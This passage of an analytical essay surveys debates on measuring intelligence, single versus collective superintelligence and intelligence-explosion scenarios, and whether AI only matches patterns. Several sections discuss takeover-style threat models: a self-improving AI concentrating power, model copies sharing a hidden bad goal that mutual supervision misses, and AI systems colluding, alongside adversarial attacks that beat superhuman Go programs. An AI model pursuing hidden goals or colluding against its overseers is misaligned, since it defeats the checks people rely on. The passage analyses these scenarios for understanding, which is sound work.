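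Legg and Hutter weight environments by simplicity because they think intelligent agents should prefer simple explanations. For example, most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, and this is the correct answer on intelligence tests, even though a more complicated formula also fits these numbers and gives 58.

A toy version with only three environments shows how much the weights matter.

| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Value for agent P | Value for agent Q |
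|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 bits | 1/4 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 4 bits | 1/16 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 10 bits | 1/1,024 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| **Weighted total** | | | **0.231** | **0.188** |

P scores higher, although Q does better in two of the three environments. But the formula gives a definite ranking only after someone has chosen a language, because the length of a program depends on the language it is written in, as it did in Minsky's search for simple ideas. In a language where environment 1 took 4 bits and environment 2 took 2, P would score 0.081 and Q would score 0.282.

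There is also no general way to calculate K. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) therefore describes the measure as a theoretical definition that cannot be used directly to test real systems. Hutter's AIXI, an idealised agent that no real computer could run, gets the highest score. Legg and Hutter showed that one scale for all minds can be defined without using people as the standard, but it is harder to argue that theirs is the only reasonable one.

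### Chollet's measure of learning

*Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) notes that the formula also works with a smaller set of environments. The AI researcher François Chollet thought a smaller set was the only sensible choice. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argued that researchers should compare machines with people on the kinds of task people can do.

Chollet also wanted to measure learning instead of skill. A developer can get almost any level of skill at a known task by building in enough knowledge or supplying enough training data, and the resulting program may be useless at anything else. He therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Leaving out the technical details, its score on a task is roughly

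skill × difficulty of generalising / (built-in knowledge + experience),

averaged over a chosen range of tasks. "Difficulty of generalising" means how far the task differs from what the system has already met.

Suppose two programs learn the same new games equally well, and each starts with 100 units of built-in knowledge. One needs 100 units of experience and the other needs 9,900. The denominator is knowledge plus experience, which is 200 for the first program and 10,000 for the second, so the first scores 50 times as high.

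Chollet compared general intelligence to physical fitness. People who run well also tend to swim and climb better than average, so a statistician could find a general factor of fitness. But even the fittest person would die at once on the surface of Venus. Human thinking has similar limits. People are very good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, probably because they evolved to navigate, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than one of the simplest computer methods. They can pack shapes into a flat space and, less well, into a three-dimensional one, but they can't do it in four dimensions.

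For these reasons Chollet rejected Legg and Hutter's absolute scale and held that the choice of tasks is subjective. But he saw no reason why human efficiency should be the maximum, and accepted that a machine might learn better than people across the full range of tasks people can do, or a wider one.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary in the form of a conversation, doubts that everything people mean by intelligence comes down to efficient learning, but accepts that efficient learning is a sign of it. The difference matters for an intelligence explosion because a machine that needed a thousand times as much experience as a human engineer would score poorly on Chollet's measure, but could still design better machines once it had that experience.

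### Szabo and Kelly on specialised minds

Others thought no choice of tasks could make a single scale work. In 2011 the computer scientist Nick Szabo pointed out that machines had taken over mental work one piece at a time, beginning with arithmetic and going on to logic, accounting and typesetting. Each of these had its own period of rapid growth, but intelligence as a whole did not. He thought this would continue, because modern economies depend on specialisation. A machine built for one job would beat a general machine at that job, so nobody would buy general machines. He accepted that computers help people make better computers, and that this might speed up economic growth until it reached physical limits.

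General machines have done better commercially than Szabo expected. Goldblum and colleagues describe how specialised programs for images, speech and text gave way to a few general designs. People now use the same language model to translate letters and write software. One reason may be cost. If 1,000 small jobs each need a program that costs $1 million to develop, together they cost $1 billion. A general system that costs $300 million could easily be the better choice, even if it does each job slightly worse. Szabo's argument works better for jobs valuable enough to justify the cost of a specialised program.

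Kevin Kelly went further in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, a 2017 essay on his website, The Technium. He wrote that nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse, a squirrel and an octopus by intelligence, because each mind combines many types of thinking, each with its own scale. A squirrel can remember where it buried thousands of acorns, which no person could do, and a pocket calculator is far better than people at arithmetic. Kelly concluded that "smarter than humans" is "a meaningless concept". He also argued that engineers always face trade-offs and cannot make one machine that is best at everything. He expected AI to produce a great variety of new minds, many of them very strange, rather than one superior to all others.

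Kelly is right that no one has ranked his list of animals. But in the primate studies, great apes outscored lemurs on many different tests, so some species can be ranked over a fairly wide range of abilities. His argument about trade-offs is weaker. Trade-offs limit what engineers can do with a given budget and technology, but both change. A new laptop is faster and lighter than one from 1995 and has more memory, although the designers of both had to compromise.

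Kelly grants that machines already exceed people in many ways, and that combinations of new minds will solve problems that people cannot. His list of possible minds includes Good's machine, a mind that can create a greater mind, which can then create a greater one still. Kelly saw no evidence that anyone was close to building it, but it is the only mind on his list that an intelligence explosion would require.

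### Ships and lamp posts

On 1 April 2017, Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues published *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines*, which pretends to prove that no machine could ever be larger than a person. One of its seven arguments is that "human-level largeness" has no meaning, because it could refer to height, weight, volume or endless other measures. Another is that human largeness is already universal, since anyone who wants to be taller can stand on a chair. In a footnote, they admit that lamp posts exceed people in "narrow dimensions".

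The joke works because a container ship is larger than a person by any measure that anybody uses. The lack of an agreed measure causes trouble only with things like lamp posts, which are taller than people but thinner. Minds can be compared in the same way. Suppose three minds have these scores out of 10 for three abilities:

| Mind | Ability 1 | Ability 2 | Ability 3 | Average, equal weights | Average, ability 2 counts three times |
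|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 2 | 7 | 6.0 | 4.4 |
| B | 6 | 5 | 6 | 5.7 | 5.4 |
| C | 10 | 8 | 9 | 9.0 | 8.6 |

The ranking of A and B depends on the weights, so it makes no sense to ask which is more intelligent without saying how much each ability counts. C ranks above both under any weights because it has the highest score for every ability. This comparison doesn't require a common unit, because we only need to know which mind is better at each ability.

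The parody therefore refutes the claim that "smarter than humans" can never mean anything. It gives no reason to think that real machines will be like C, and the more abilities there are, the harder it is to surpass people in every one. Suppose a machine has a 99% chance of beating people at each of 1,000 tasks, and the outcomes are independent. It will win at about 990, but its chance of winning at all 1,000 is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%. Kelly could well be right that no single machine will do everything better than people. But this machine would still meet Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, which requires it to outperform people only in nearly every domain.

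An intelligence explosion might need much less than that. If ability 2 in the table is designing AI, then B is better placed than A to start one, even though A has the higher average.

### LeCun and Hassabis

The argument reached a wider public in December 2025, when two of the best-known people in AI disagreed about it openly. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that LeCun, then about to leave his job as an AI researcher at Meta, said on a podcast that there is "no such thing as general intelligence". He said that people are highly specialised and only imagine that they are general. His example was chess, which he thinks people play terribly because their brains lack the memory to search through the possible moves.

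Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted the practical lesson of No Free Lunch, that any finite system must specialise to some degree in the problems it learns from. But he held that a brain could in principle learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He also found it amazing that people had invented chess, science and the Boeing 747 with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

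"In principle" here leaves out limits on time and memory. A person with enough paper could carry out the steps of a chess program by hand, but if the program examines a million positions a second and the person manages one a minute, each second of the program's work will take the person nearly two years. Kelly had made the same objection in 2017, when he wrote that all computers are equivalent only if time and memory do not matter. Hassabis's other point is better because it is about things that people have actually done. People learned to design aircraft, although nothing in the life of a hunter-gatherer required it.

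LeCun is also less opposed to the idea of superhuman machines than he sounds. He called forecasts of AGI within a year or two delusional, but he has discussed what would happen if AI became far more capable than people, which would be hard to do if comparing the two were meaningless.

### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

LeCun and three co-authors set out a fuller version of his case in February 2026 in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They argue that Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player of all time, is not good at chess, because it is not particularly difficult to write a program that plays much better, and that he seems good only in comparison with other people.

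This is a fair point about how well people play chess, but generality depends on how many different things they can do. Someone can be mediocre at a thousand tasks and still be very general. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. That is true if every computable problem counts equally, but nearly all of those problems have no pattern, and nobody will ever need to solve them.

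Goldfeder and colleagues next argue that if a system divides a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks, each task gets almost nothing, so a specialist will always do better. Real systems have a finite number of tasks, however, and what they learn from one can help with another. They accept that this happens when tasks have something in common, but point out that unrelated tasks can interfere during training. They doubt that one AI could be the best at folding both proteins and laundry unless it contained a separate specialist for each. They also say that generality is not bad in itself.

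In place of AGI, they propose Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI), which can adapt to exceed people at any task people can do and can also learn useful tasks that people cannot. They would measure progress by how quickly a system learns. They leave open what counts as useful, so it is unclear how far beyond human tasks an SAI would have to go.

Goldfeder and colleagues deny that intelligence is general, but the goal they propose for AI research is close to the idea it is meant to replace, and would satisfy most definitions of superintelligence. An SAI that had learned and remembered every human task would be like mind C in the table. Even if it learned the tasks one at a time or handed them to separate specialists, people would no longer be better at any of them.

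### Strange intelligence

The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, make a more careful case against the single scale. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are a great many possible goals and environments, and no correct way to count or weight them. One model might give a system an overall score of 3.56, but someone could always construct an about equally plausible model that gave a very different score. Graphs of an intelligence explosion and Bostrom's equation both depend on such a score.

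Chilson and Schwitzgebel call human intelligence familiar and AI strange, meaning that AI combines superhuman ability with mistakes few people would make. Their idea develops the philosopher Susan Schneider's account of "savant" systems, which far exceed people at some tasks and fall far below them at others. On this view, a machine need not become like a person before it becomes much more capable.

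Chilson and Schwitzgebel apply this to image-recognition programs. Researchers can alter a picture so slightly that people see no difference but the program gives it an absurd label. Critics often take such mistakes as proof that the program understands nothing. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare them to optical illusions, which nobody treats as evidence that people lack intelligence. For the same reason, they warn against inferring too much from success. In people, a high IQ score may go with other abilities, but nobody should assume that it does in a machine.

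They concede that chess programs are narrower than people "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness", so some comparisons come out the same under any reasonable weighting. Their argument therefore leaves open the possibility of a machine that beats people on almost any plausible measure, even though it rules out a precise score for every mind. They think such a machine is unlikely, and expect people to stay ahead at some things for as long as brains and machines work differently. A different design makes different weaknesses likely, but they need not be permanent if engineers notice them.

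### Realists and pluralists

*Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) traces many of these disagreements to two views that researchers seldom state. Realists believe that intelligence is a single capacity that systems have to different degrees. Pluralists believe that there are many separate capacities, each tied to a particular kind of body and environment, and that no single standard applies to all of them.

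Realists and pluralists can draw opposite conclusions from the same results. When GPT-4, a language model from 2023, did well in many subjects, realists saw an early form of general intelligence, while pluralists saw a program that had absorbed enough statistical patterns to pass many tests. They also disagree about how to describe a desert ant finding its way home. A realist would say that the ant and a hiker both have to plan a route and solve that problem in different ways. A pluralist would say that "planning a route" is a human description and that the ant is doing something else.

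Realists who want a ranking have to explain why their way of combining environments is the right one, which was the difficulty with Legg and Hutter's formula. Some realists make only the weaker claim that there is a best way to use a given amount of time and memory, so different systems may be best under different limits. Pluralists have the same problem as people who define intelligence as adaptation. If every way of coping with an environment counts, even bacteria are intelligent and the word no longer distinguishes anything. Oldenburg and colleagues acknowledge this problem and do not try to settle the debate. They note that researchers can combine the two views, for example by believing in one underlying capacity but testing each ability separately because nobody yet has a good universal test.

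Some of the disagreement may come from using the word "intelligence" for several things. Rosenbloom (2026), in *From Scientific Controversies to Structured Understandings*, finds three in the existing definitions: acting rationally here and now, continuing to learn over a lifetime, and having a full range of capacities such as language, feelings and cooperation. A chess program that never changes may do very well on the first and fail the second. Rosenbloom tentatively suggests that all three have adaptivity in common.

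Oldenburg and colleagues suggest that pluralists could compare systems by narrower properties, such as efficiency, inventiveness, or danger to others. Two research teams could then agree that one machine produces more working chip designs than another and uses less energy, without agreeing on which is more intelligent.

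## One superintelligent mind or many cooperating ones: the dispute from 2008 to 2026

People who agree that machines will design better machines still disagree about who would benefit from each improvement. A system that could keep its improvements to itself might pull far ahead of the others. If improvements spread quickly, many systems would advance together, perhaps as something like Bostrom's collective superintelligence. This dispute began several years before Bostrom's book.

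### Hanson and Yudkowsky

In late 2008 Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated the subject in a long series of blog posts, which became the book *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" is slang for an AI that improves itself so fast that it soon overpowers the rest of the world. Both men thought that machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century and that few events in history would compare with it. Hanson saw a less than 1% chance that a single hand-written AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, and he thought Yudkowsky put the chance at over 10%.

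Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool, which owns a set of tools that are good for improving one another. It uses each improved version to make the next and tells outsiders almost nothing. It plans to continue until its costs are so low that it can take over most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that this could work, and then described the person who had come closest to trying it. In 1962 the engineer Douglas Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 the team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up without displacing any competitors. Hanson argued that this happened because good tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones come from a large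 community of builders and users.

His other evidence came from the history of growth. He counted perhaps four occasions when a faster kind of growth began: with animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about 2 million years ago, farming about 10,000 years ago and industry about 200 years ago. Some early innovations had a single winner, as when the form of life that exists today seems to have wiped out every trace of any other. The gains from farming and industry spread more widely, which Hanson thought was mainly because rivals could see what worked and copy it.

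*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes Hanson's view as a gradual revolution, in which each invention leads to others, as gears led to the steam engine and the railway. It would not feel gradual to people living through it, since Hanson guessed from earlier transitions that the next one would take a few years at most and leave the economy doubling every week to every month. Even doubling every month, an economy grows 4,096-fold in a year. Hanson also expected an explosion, but he thought an economy of specialists would share it.

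Yudkowsky's list of takeovers, which omitted farming and industry, began with the molecule that started life by copying itself. Before it existed, a star that burned unusually long did nothing to make the next star burn longer, so successes did not build on one another. The molecule's copies contained errors, some of which made them better at copying themselves, and the search for good designs became cumulative. His second example was the human brain, which designs things far faster than natural selection does, as Vinge had also pointed out.

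Yudkowsky thought a self-improving AI would be a bigger break than either. Natural selection produced brains, but brains have hardly changed how natural selection works. Scientists improve science, but they still think with brains much like those of the first farmers. In both cases, the process that produces the improvements stays nearly the same. An AI that could rewrite all its own code would improve that process too, and Yudkowsky expected its progress either to stall or to accelerate explosively. Engelbart's tools had helped his team without improving anyone's brain, so Yudkowsky thought the feedback was too weak for an explosion.

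Hanson replied that economists had tested their ideas about growth on many cases, while Yudkowsky was relying on his own untested theory. Yudkowsky answered that a trend is no guide once its cause has changed. Human engineers produced the steady improvement in computer chips, so the record does not show how fast chips would improve if the engineers thought a million times faster. Hanson granted a 25 to 50 percent chance that his series of growth rates would not continue.

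Both men had few cases to go on. Engelbart's failure involved people with better tools, so it is only weak evidence about a machine that does its own research. Yudkowsky's example of the human brain could support either one winner or many, depending on whether one counts species or people. Humans pulled far ahead of every other species, but they did it by learning from one another, and no individual pulled far ahead of the rest.

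### Chollet and the octopus

François Chollet's essay *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017) argued that a brain is only one part of a system that includes a body, an environment and a culture. A newborn human brain in the body of an octopus, he wrote, might not survive for more than a few days. He concluded that improving the brain would achieve little unless the rest of the system improved with it. Yudkowsky answered the essay point by point in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where he works.

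| Chollet's argument | Yudkowsky's reply |
|---|---|
| Human intelligence is specialised in being human, as an octopus's is in being an octopus. | People can walk on the Moon and octopuses cannot, so the human specialism is much broader. |
| Very clever people do not gain power in proportion to their intelligence. | Human brains are all nearly alike. The cleverest chimpanzee shows nothing about what people can do. |
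| Civilisation will build superhuman AI. No single mind could, including the AI. | One program learned more about Go in three days than all human players ever had. |
| Science already feeds on itself, and its progress is only linear. | The world economy also feeds on itself, and it has grown exponentially. |

To explain what "broader" means, Yudkowsky used an old rule for predicting a coin that may be biased. After M heads and N tails, the rule gives the next toss a probability of heads of

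(M + 1) / (M + N + 2).

Before any tosses, the rule puts the chance of heads at 1/2. After 150 heads and 75 tails, it puts it at 151/227, or about 67%. A program that always answers "73%" does slightly better than the rule on one particular coin and badly on most others. The rule learns the bias of any coin. A person can do that roughly, and can also notice that a coin keeps landing heads, tails, tails, which the rule would treat as a coin with a one-third chance of heads. Each of the three handles more kinds of sequence than the one before, though none is best at everything.

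The Go program was DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, which learned entirely by playing against itself. It is strong evidence that a single system can overtake centuries of shared human knowledge, at least in fields where it can practice easily. Go has exact rules, so a computer can play millions of games. Nobody can run a million drug trials that way, so Chollet's point about the environment still applies in such fields. Yudkowsky replied that needing some experience is different from needing a great deal. That is true, but neither of them had measurements of how much experience AI research requires.

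Yudkowsky also cited a chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat thousands of people, who were led by four chess masters and coordinated their moves in an online forum. He concluded that human brains combine inefficiently, because people have to communicate in words. Chess may exaggerate the problem, since a single move that doesn't fit the plan can lose the game. The 400 or so engineers who design a chip can divide the work much more easily.

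Yudkowsky's point about the world economy refutes Chollet's claim that systems that feed on themselves can't grow exponentially. But the economy is a collective, so its growth is better evidence that a civilisation can accelerate than that a single mind can. He broadly agreed with Chollet that recent scientific progress had been linear, and blamed human bureaucracy.

### Drexler's services

The engineer K. Eric Drexler accepted that AI might improve itself explosively but doubted that any single mind would be involved. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argued that people imagine advanced AI as a mind because the minds they know best are human. His slides for a workshop that January, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), give the argument in a few steps:

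1. AI systems come from research and development.
2. They perform tasks, or in other words provide services.
3. In time they will be able to do the tasks that people do, and more.
4. Research and development is itself a collection of tasks, so AI can take it over.
5. AI technology then improves itself, and eventually there are AI services for almost everything, including the service of developing new ones.

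In this account, the technology as a whole improves recursively even if no program rewrites itself. One service might propose designs for neural networks, a second might produce training data, and a third might test the results. Drexler thought that with such services available, a self-modifying agent would be easier to build but less worth building, because the services would already do what people wanted it for. He also warned that the services could help malicious people, including those who wanted to build a dangerous agent.

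Drexler expected specialised systems to provide specialised services. Four years later he acknowledged that a single general language model could provide many of them. This weakens his case that general ability would come from combining many narrow programs. His account of how AI improves has held up better, because developers now routinely use one model to produce training data for another, without either model having to alter itself.

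In December 2025 Nenad Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind applied a similar idea to AI agents. They argued in *Distributional AGI Safety* that general ability might first appear in a group of agents with complementary skills, even though no single agent has it. They called this "patchwork AGI" and pointed out that safety tests of one agent at a time could miss it.

### A social history of intelligence

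In March 2026 the sociologist James Evans, the philosopher Benjamin Bratton and the Google researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas made the most sweeping case for the collective view. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, called the idea of one titanic machine mind "almost certainly wrong in its most fundamental assumption". They argued that every earlier leap in intelligence created a new kind of group instead of improving individual brains:

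- Primates became more intelligent as their social groups grew.
- Language let people accumulate knowledge over generations.
- Writing, law and bureaucracy let institutions do things that none of their members understood. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not know what the whole system did for the economy.
- Language models learn from the written record of all this social activity.

They therefore expect the next leap to come from billions of people working with even more AI agents, in teams that constantly change. An agent with a hard problem might copy itself, give each copy part of the work, and combine the results.

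The first step in this history is doubtful, because Reader and colleagues found that group size contributed almost nothing to primates' general scores. The steps involving language and writing have much better support from research on cumulative culture. Even so, human ancestors' brains grew several-fold as they became so capable. As Yudkowsky remarked in 2008, four chimpanzees do not add up to one human, so a group's abilities depend partly on its members.

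Past leaps might also be a poor guide because people cannot enlarge their brains or copy their memories into somebody else's, so they can tackle a very large problem only by dividing it up and talking. Engineers can enlarge a model and copy it exactly. Dividing up work may still be worthwhile for machines, since parallel workers finish sooner, but machines don't have the limits that force people to do it.

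### The study of inner dialogue

Evans and colleagues also claim that a single model can contain a society. They base this on *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026), which Evans and Agüera y Arcas co-wrote. A reasoning model is a language model trained by reward to write out intermediate steps before it answers. Kim and colleagues gave 8,262 problems in logic, mathematics, science and other subjects to two such models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. They compared the two models' written reasoning with that of ordinary language models, including one built on the same base as each.

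Kim and colleagues then used another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to count four signs of conversation in all the reasoning: posing a question and answering it, shifting to another viewpoint, conflict between viewpoints, and reconciling them. After adjusting for the problem and the length of the text, they found that questions with answers were 34.5 percentage points more common in DeepSeek-R1's reasoning than in its ordinary counterpart's, and 45.9 points more common in QwQ-32B's than in its counterpart's. Shifts of viewpoint were more common by 21.3 and 37.8 points, respectively. DeepSeek-R1 used most of these behaviours more on harder problems.

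Gemini also divided the reasoning among separate voices and described their personalities. In one chemistry problem it identified five, including a sceptic who kept checking the others' assumptions. The researchers tested whether it could count speakers by giving it transcripts of 1,196 human debates without the speakers' names. Its counts correlated with the true numbers at 0.86. This shows that Gemini can tell real speakers apart, but it doesn't establish that the models' reasoning contains separate speakers, because a person working alone who writes "wait, that can't be right" in a notebook might also look like two people.

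Kim and colleagues next tested whether conversation causes better reasoning. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks down a network's internal activity into thousands of features, each active in particular contexts. One feature was active when someone expressed surprise or realisation with words such as "Oh!", usually in conversation. They strengthened or weakened this feature in a small model derived from DeepSeek-R1 while it played an arithmetic game called Countdown. One puzzle is to make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4, and a solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

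| Surprise feature | Puzzles solved, out of 1,024 |
|---|---|
| Weakened | 23.8% |
| Unchanged | 27.1% |
| Strengthened | 54.8% |

Strengthening the feature doubled the model's accuracy and increased all four signs of conversation. Conversation in general seems to have a smaller effect. Strengthening randomly chosen conversational features raised accuracy only about 4 percentage points more than strengthening randomly chosen features of other kinds.

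Surprise may help partly because it prompts the model to check its work. When the researchers strengthened the feature, the model checked its result almost six more times per puzzle, which is useful in a game that can be won by trying one combination after another. In their statistical analysis, checking and similar strategies accounted for about a fifth of the effect on accuracy. The analysis treats the rest as a direct effect and does not explain how the feature produced it.

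In a further experiment, the researchers trained a small model, Qwen-2.5-3B, to play Countdown, rewarding it mainly for correct answers and slightly for correct formatting. Its accuracy rose from almost nothing to about 58%. It also began to ask itself questions and raise objections, without being rewarded for either. Another version first learned from dialogues that solved such problems, and a third from monologues that solved the same ones. After 40 rounds of training, the dialogue version solved about 38% of puzzles and the monologue version 28%. The version without this preparation eventually caught up with the dialogue version. The gap was wider with another small model, Llama-3.2-3B, whose dialogue version reached 40% after 150 rounds while its monologue version reached 18%.

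This is good evidence that a conversational style helps small models learn this kind of puzzle. Evans and colleagues make the broader claim that conversation "causally accounts for" the advantage of leading reasoning models on hard problems, but the causal test used a much smaller model and an arithmetic game.

### Whether inner dialogue makes a society

Evans and colleagues find it striking that models develop these dialogues without being trained to. However, the models had already learned to predict human text, which is full of interviews, online arguments and worked solutions in which the writer has second thoughts. Reward could make these habits more common without the model having to invent them. The experiments suggest that conversation is a good way to use what a model has learned from people, but they don't show that every intelligence has to reason socially. AlphaGo Zero learned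 without human games or text. Its games against itself could be called social, but they involved no discussion.

Kim and colleagues take no position on whether the reasoning is a discussion among simulated people or one mind imitating a discussion. The answer matters little to the dispute between Hanson and Yudkowsky, because all the voices come from one network, which one company trained and controls. If that model pulled far ahead of its rivals, the result would be what Yudkowsky predicted, even if the model reasoned through internal debate.

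### A thousand copies of one model

Running many copies of a model looks more like a society, but copies tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose n copies each estimate some quantity and someone takes the average. If the errors of any two copies have a correlation of ρ, the average is as accurate as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent estimates. For a thousand copies, this gives:

| Correlation between errors | Equivalent number of independent estimates |
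|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 91 |
| 0.1 | 9.9 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 1 |

Even a modest correlation between the copies' errors removes most of the benefit of using many copies. Developers can lower this correlation by giving the copies different information, tools or instructions, or by using models from several companies. Shared errors matter less when the copies divide up a job, such as searching a thousand documents, or when something else can check the answers. If a thousand copies try to prove a theorem and a proof-checking program accepts one of the proofs, it doesn't matter that the other 999 failed in the same way.

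Copies may also share aims. If training gives a model a bad goal, every copy has that goal, and having the copies supervise one another may not reveal it. Yudkowsky wrote in MIRI's reply to Chollet that it matters little whether one imagines a hundred agents or one, as long as they pursue goals coherently when seen from outside. Drexler disagreed that a group of AI systems would naturally act as one. He thought designers could easily disrupt collusion, for example by giving systems different knowledge and making them compete to find faults in each other's proposals.

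Yudkowsky's description fits a thousand copies of one model with the same owner and instructions, while Drexler's fits rival models with different owners. Evans and colleagues want governments to run AI systems that check the AI systems of companies and other branches of government. They specify that these systems should have distinct values. The proposal depends on this because a government auditor built on the same model as the system it audits could easily miss the same things.

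### Explosive growth without a single mind

A collective can also grow explosively. The research organisation Forethought estimated how fast in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). The amount of computing power available for running AI models was growing about 2.5-fold a year, and the cost of running a model of given ability was falling about tenfold. Together these would let the number of AI workers grow 2.5 × 10 = 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows by about 4%. Suppose AI systems start by doing 1% as much research as people. After three years at these rates, they would be doing

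0.01 × 25³ / 1.04³ ≈ 139

times as much as people. None of the AI workers would have to be more intelligent than a human researcher. Forethought thinks that 25-fold is probably too low, because developers could also use the extra computing power to run more capable models.

The calculation applies only if AI systems can replace human researchers and the trends continue. It also measures effort, and 139 times the effort might not produce 139 times the discoveries, especially if researchers make the easy ones first. Forethought expects mathematics and computer science to speed up more than particle physics or drug development, which depend on slow or expensive experiments. Overall, it forecasts a century of technological progress in less than ten years.

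Who would gain from such growth depends on how the feedback works. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill, also at Forethought, distinguished three feedback loops. AI can write better AI software, design better chips, and help to build and run the factories that make more chips. A company can start using better software the same day and keep it secret, so an explosion through software alone would tend to concentrate power in one company or country, which is close to what Yudkowsky described. New chips take longer to reach the data centre, and making them involves suppliers in many countries, who would all expect a share of the gains. An explosion that also needed chips and factories would start more slowly and look more like Hanson's economy of specialists, although it could still become very fast.

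## Whether AI systems only match patterns: the evidence from 2016 to 2026

Critics often say that AI systems only match patterns. If they are right, a machine could do well on familiar problems and still never produce the really new designs that an intelligence explosion requires. But people mean at least three things by "only match patterns", and evidence against one may not count against the others.

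### Three senses of the charge

Suppose a language model correctly answers 36 + 59. It could have got there in several ways.

| What the model may be doing | In this example | What would count against the charge |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling stored text | It has met "36 + 59 = 95" and repeats it | Right answers to problems that cannot have been in its training data |
| Using a statistical shortcut | Sums like this one are often in the nineties, so it picks a likely number | Right answers even when the usual regularities are missing or misleading |
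| Applying a learned procedure or model of the world | It has a method that works for any two such numbers | Success by a method that none of its examples contained |

There are only 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99, so a model could memorise every sum. There are about 10⁴⁰ pairs of 20-digit numbers, too many for any computer to store their sums. A shortcut is harder to rule out than memorisation, because a good one gives the right answer most of the time. Researchers have to find cases where the shortcut and the real method give different answers.

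Most of what people do with their schooling is apply procedures they learned, so it is hardly a fault when a machine does the same. This would limit a machine only if it could never go beyond the procedures it had learned.

### Move 37 and the ring of stones

In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one. Its 37th move in the second game proved strong, though some expert commentators first thought it was a mistake. AlphaGo had learned to predict human moves from about 30 million positions, and it estimated the chance of a human playing that move at about 1 in 10,000. It chose the move anyway because it had also trained by playing against itself, and a search guided by that training favoured it. Recall cannot explain this choice, and AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned without any human games.

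Go programs can play at a superhuman level without understanding the game better than people in every respect. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes a program trained purely to beat KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public. The attacking program won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, and 72% even when KataGo examined ten million positions per move. Yet it played Go badly enough to lose to amateurs. Its best trick was to let KataGo build a large ring of stones and then capture it, a danger that KataGo did not detect until it was too late. Human experts learned the trick and beat several superhuman programs with it.

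One possible explanation is that KataGo's network had learned a shortcut for judging whether a group of stones was safe, which works extremely well for ordinary shapes but fails when the group forms a closed loop. Such loops rarely arise in games between good players, so millions of practice games would hardly ever have exposed the error.

KataGo's developers began adding such positions to its practice games in December 2022, but attackers could still beat it. According to *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), a new attacker used a different trick to beat the strongest network from the end of 2023 in 91% of games when KataGo searched only a little. Another attacker used rings to beat a network from May 2024 in 56% of games, although that network searched much further. A professional who lost to a ring would probably watch for rings in the next game, but KataGo was still vulnerable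 after a great many examples. This is a clear case of what Chilson and Schwitzgebel call strange intelligence.

### Stochastic parrots

The best-known version of the charge comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues. The paper describes a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to how they usually combine, without any reference to meaning. "Stochastic" means governed by chance. Much of the paper concerns the cost of large models and the prejudices in their training text, but people came to use the phrase "stochastic parrots" apart from those concerns.

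It combines a claim about how models produce text with a claim about meaning. The first is testable, and most of the experiments below bear on it. The second is harder to test, because someone who thinks words get their meaning from a speaker's intentions or interactions with the world can accept every experimental result and still deny that a model means anything.

Language models have also changed since 2021. Developers now reward them for solving problems as well as for predicting text, so "stitching together" no longer accurately describes what training favours. In November 2026 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson used "stochastic parrots" as a joke in the title of *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026). He had to add a note for readers who missed the irony and told him off for demeaning the models.

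### Ciphers and likely sentences

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, looked for shortcuts by asking what a language model's training would favour, much as Karpathy later did. They took the approach from biology. Clark's nutcracker, for example, has a good memory for places because it depends on seeds it has buried. Likewise, a system trained to predict internet text should tend to produce likely text, even when the task calls for unlikely text.

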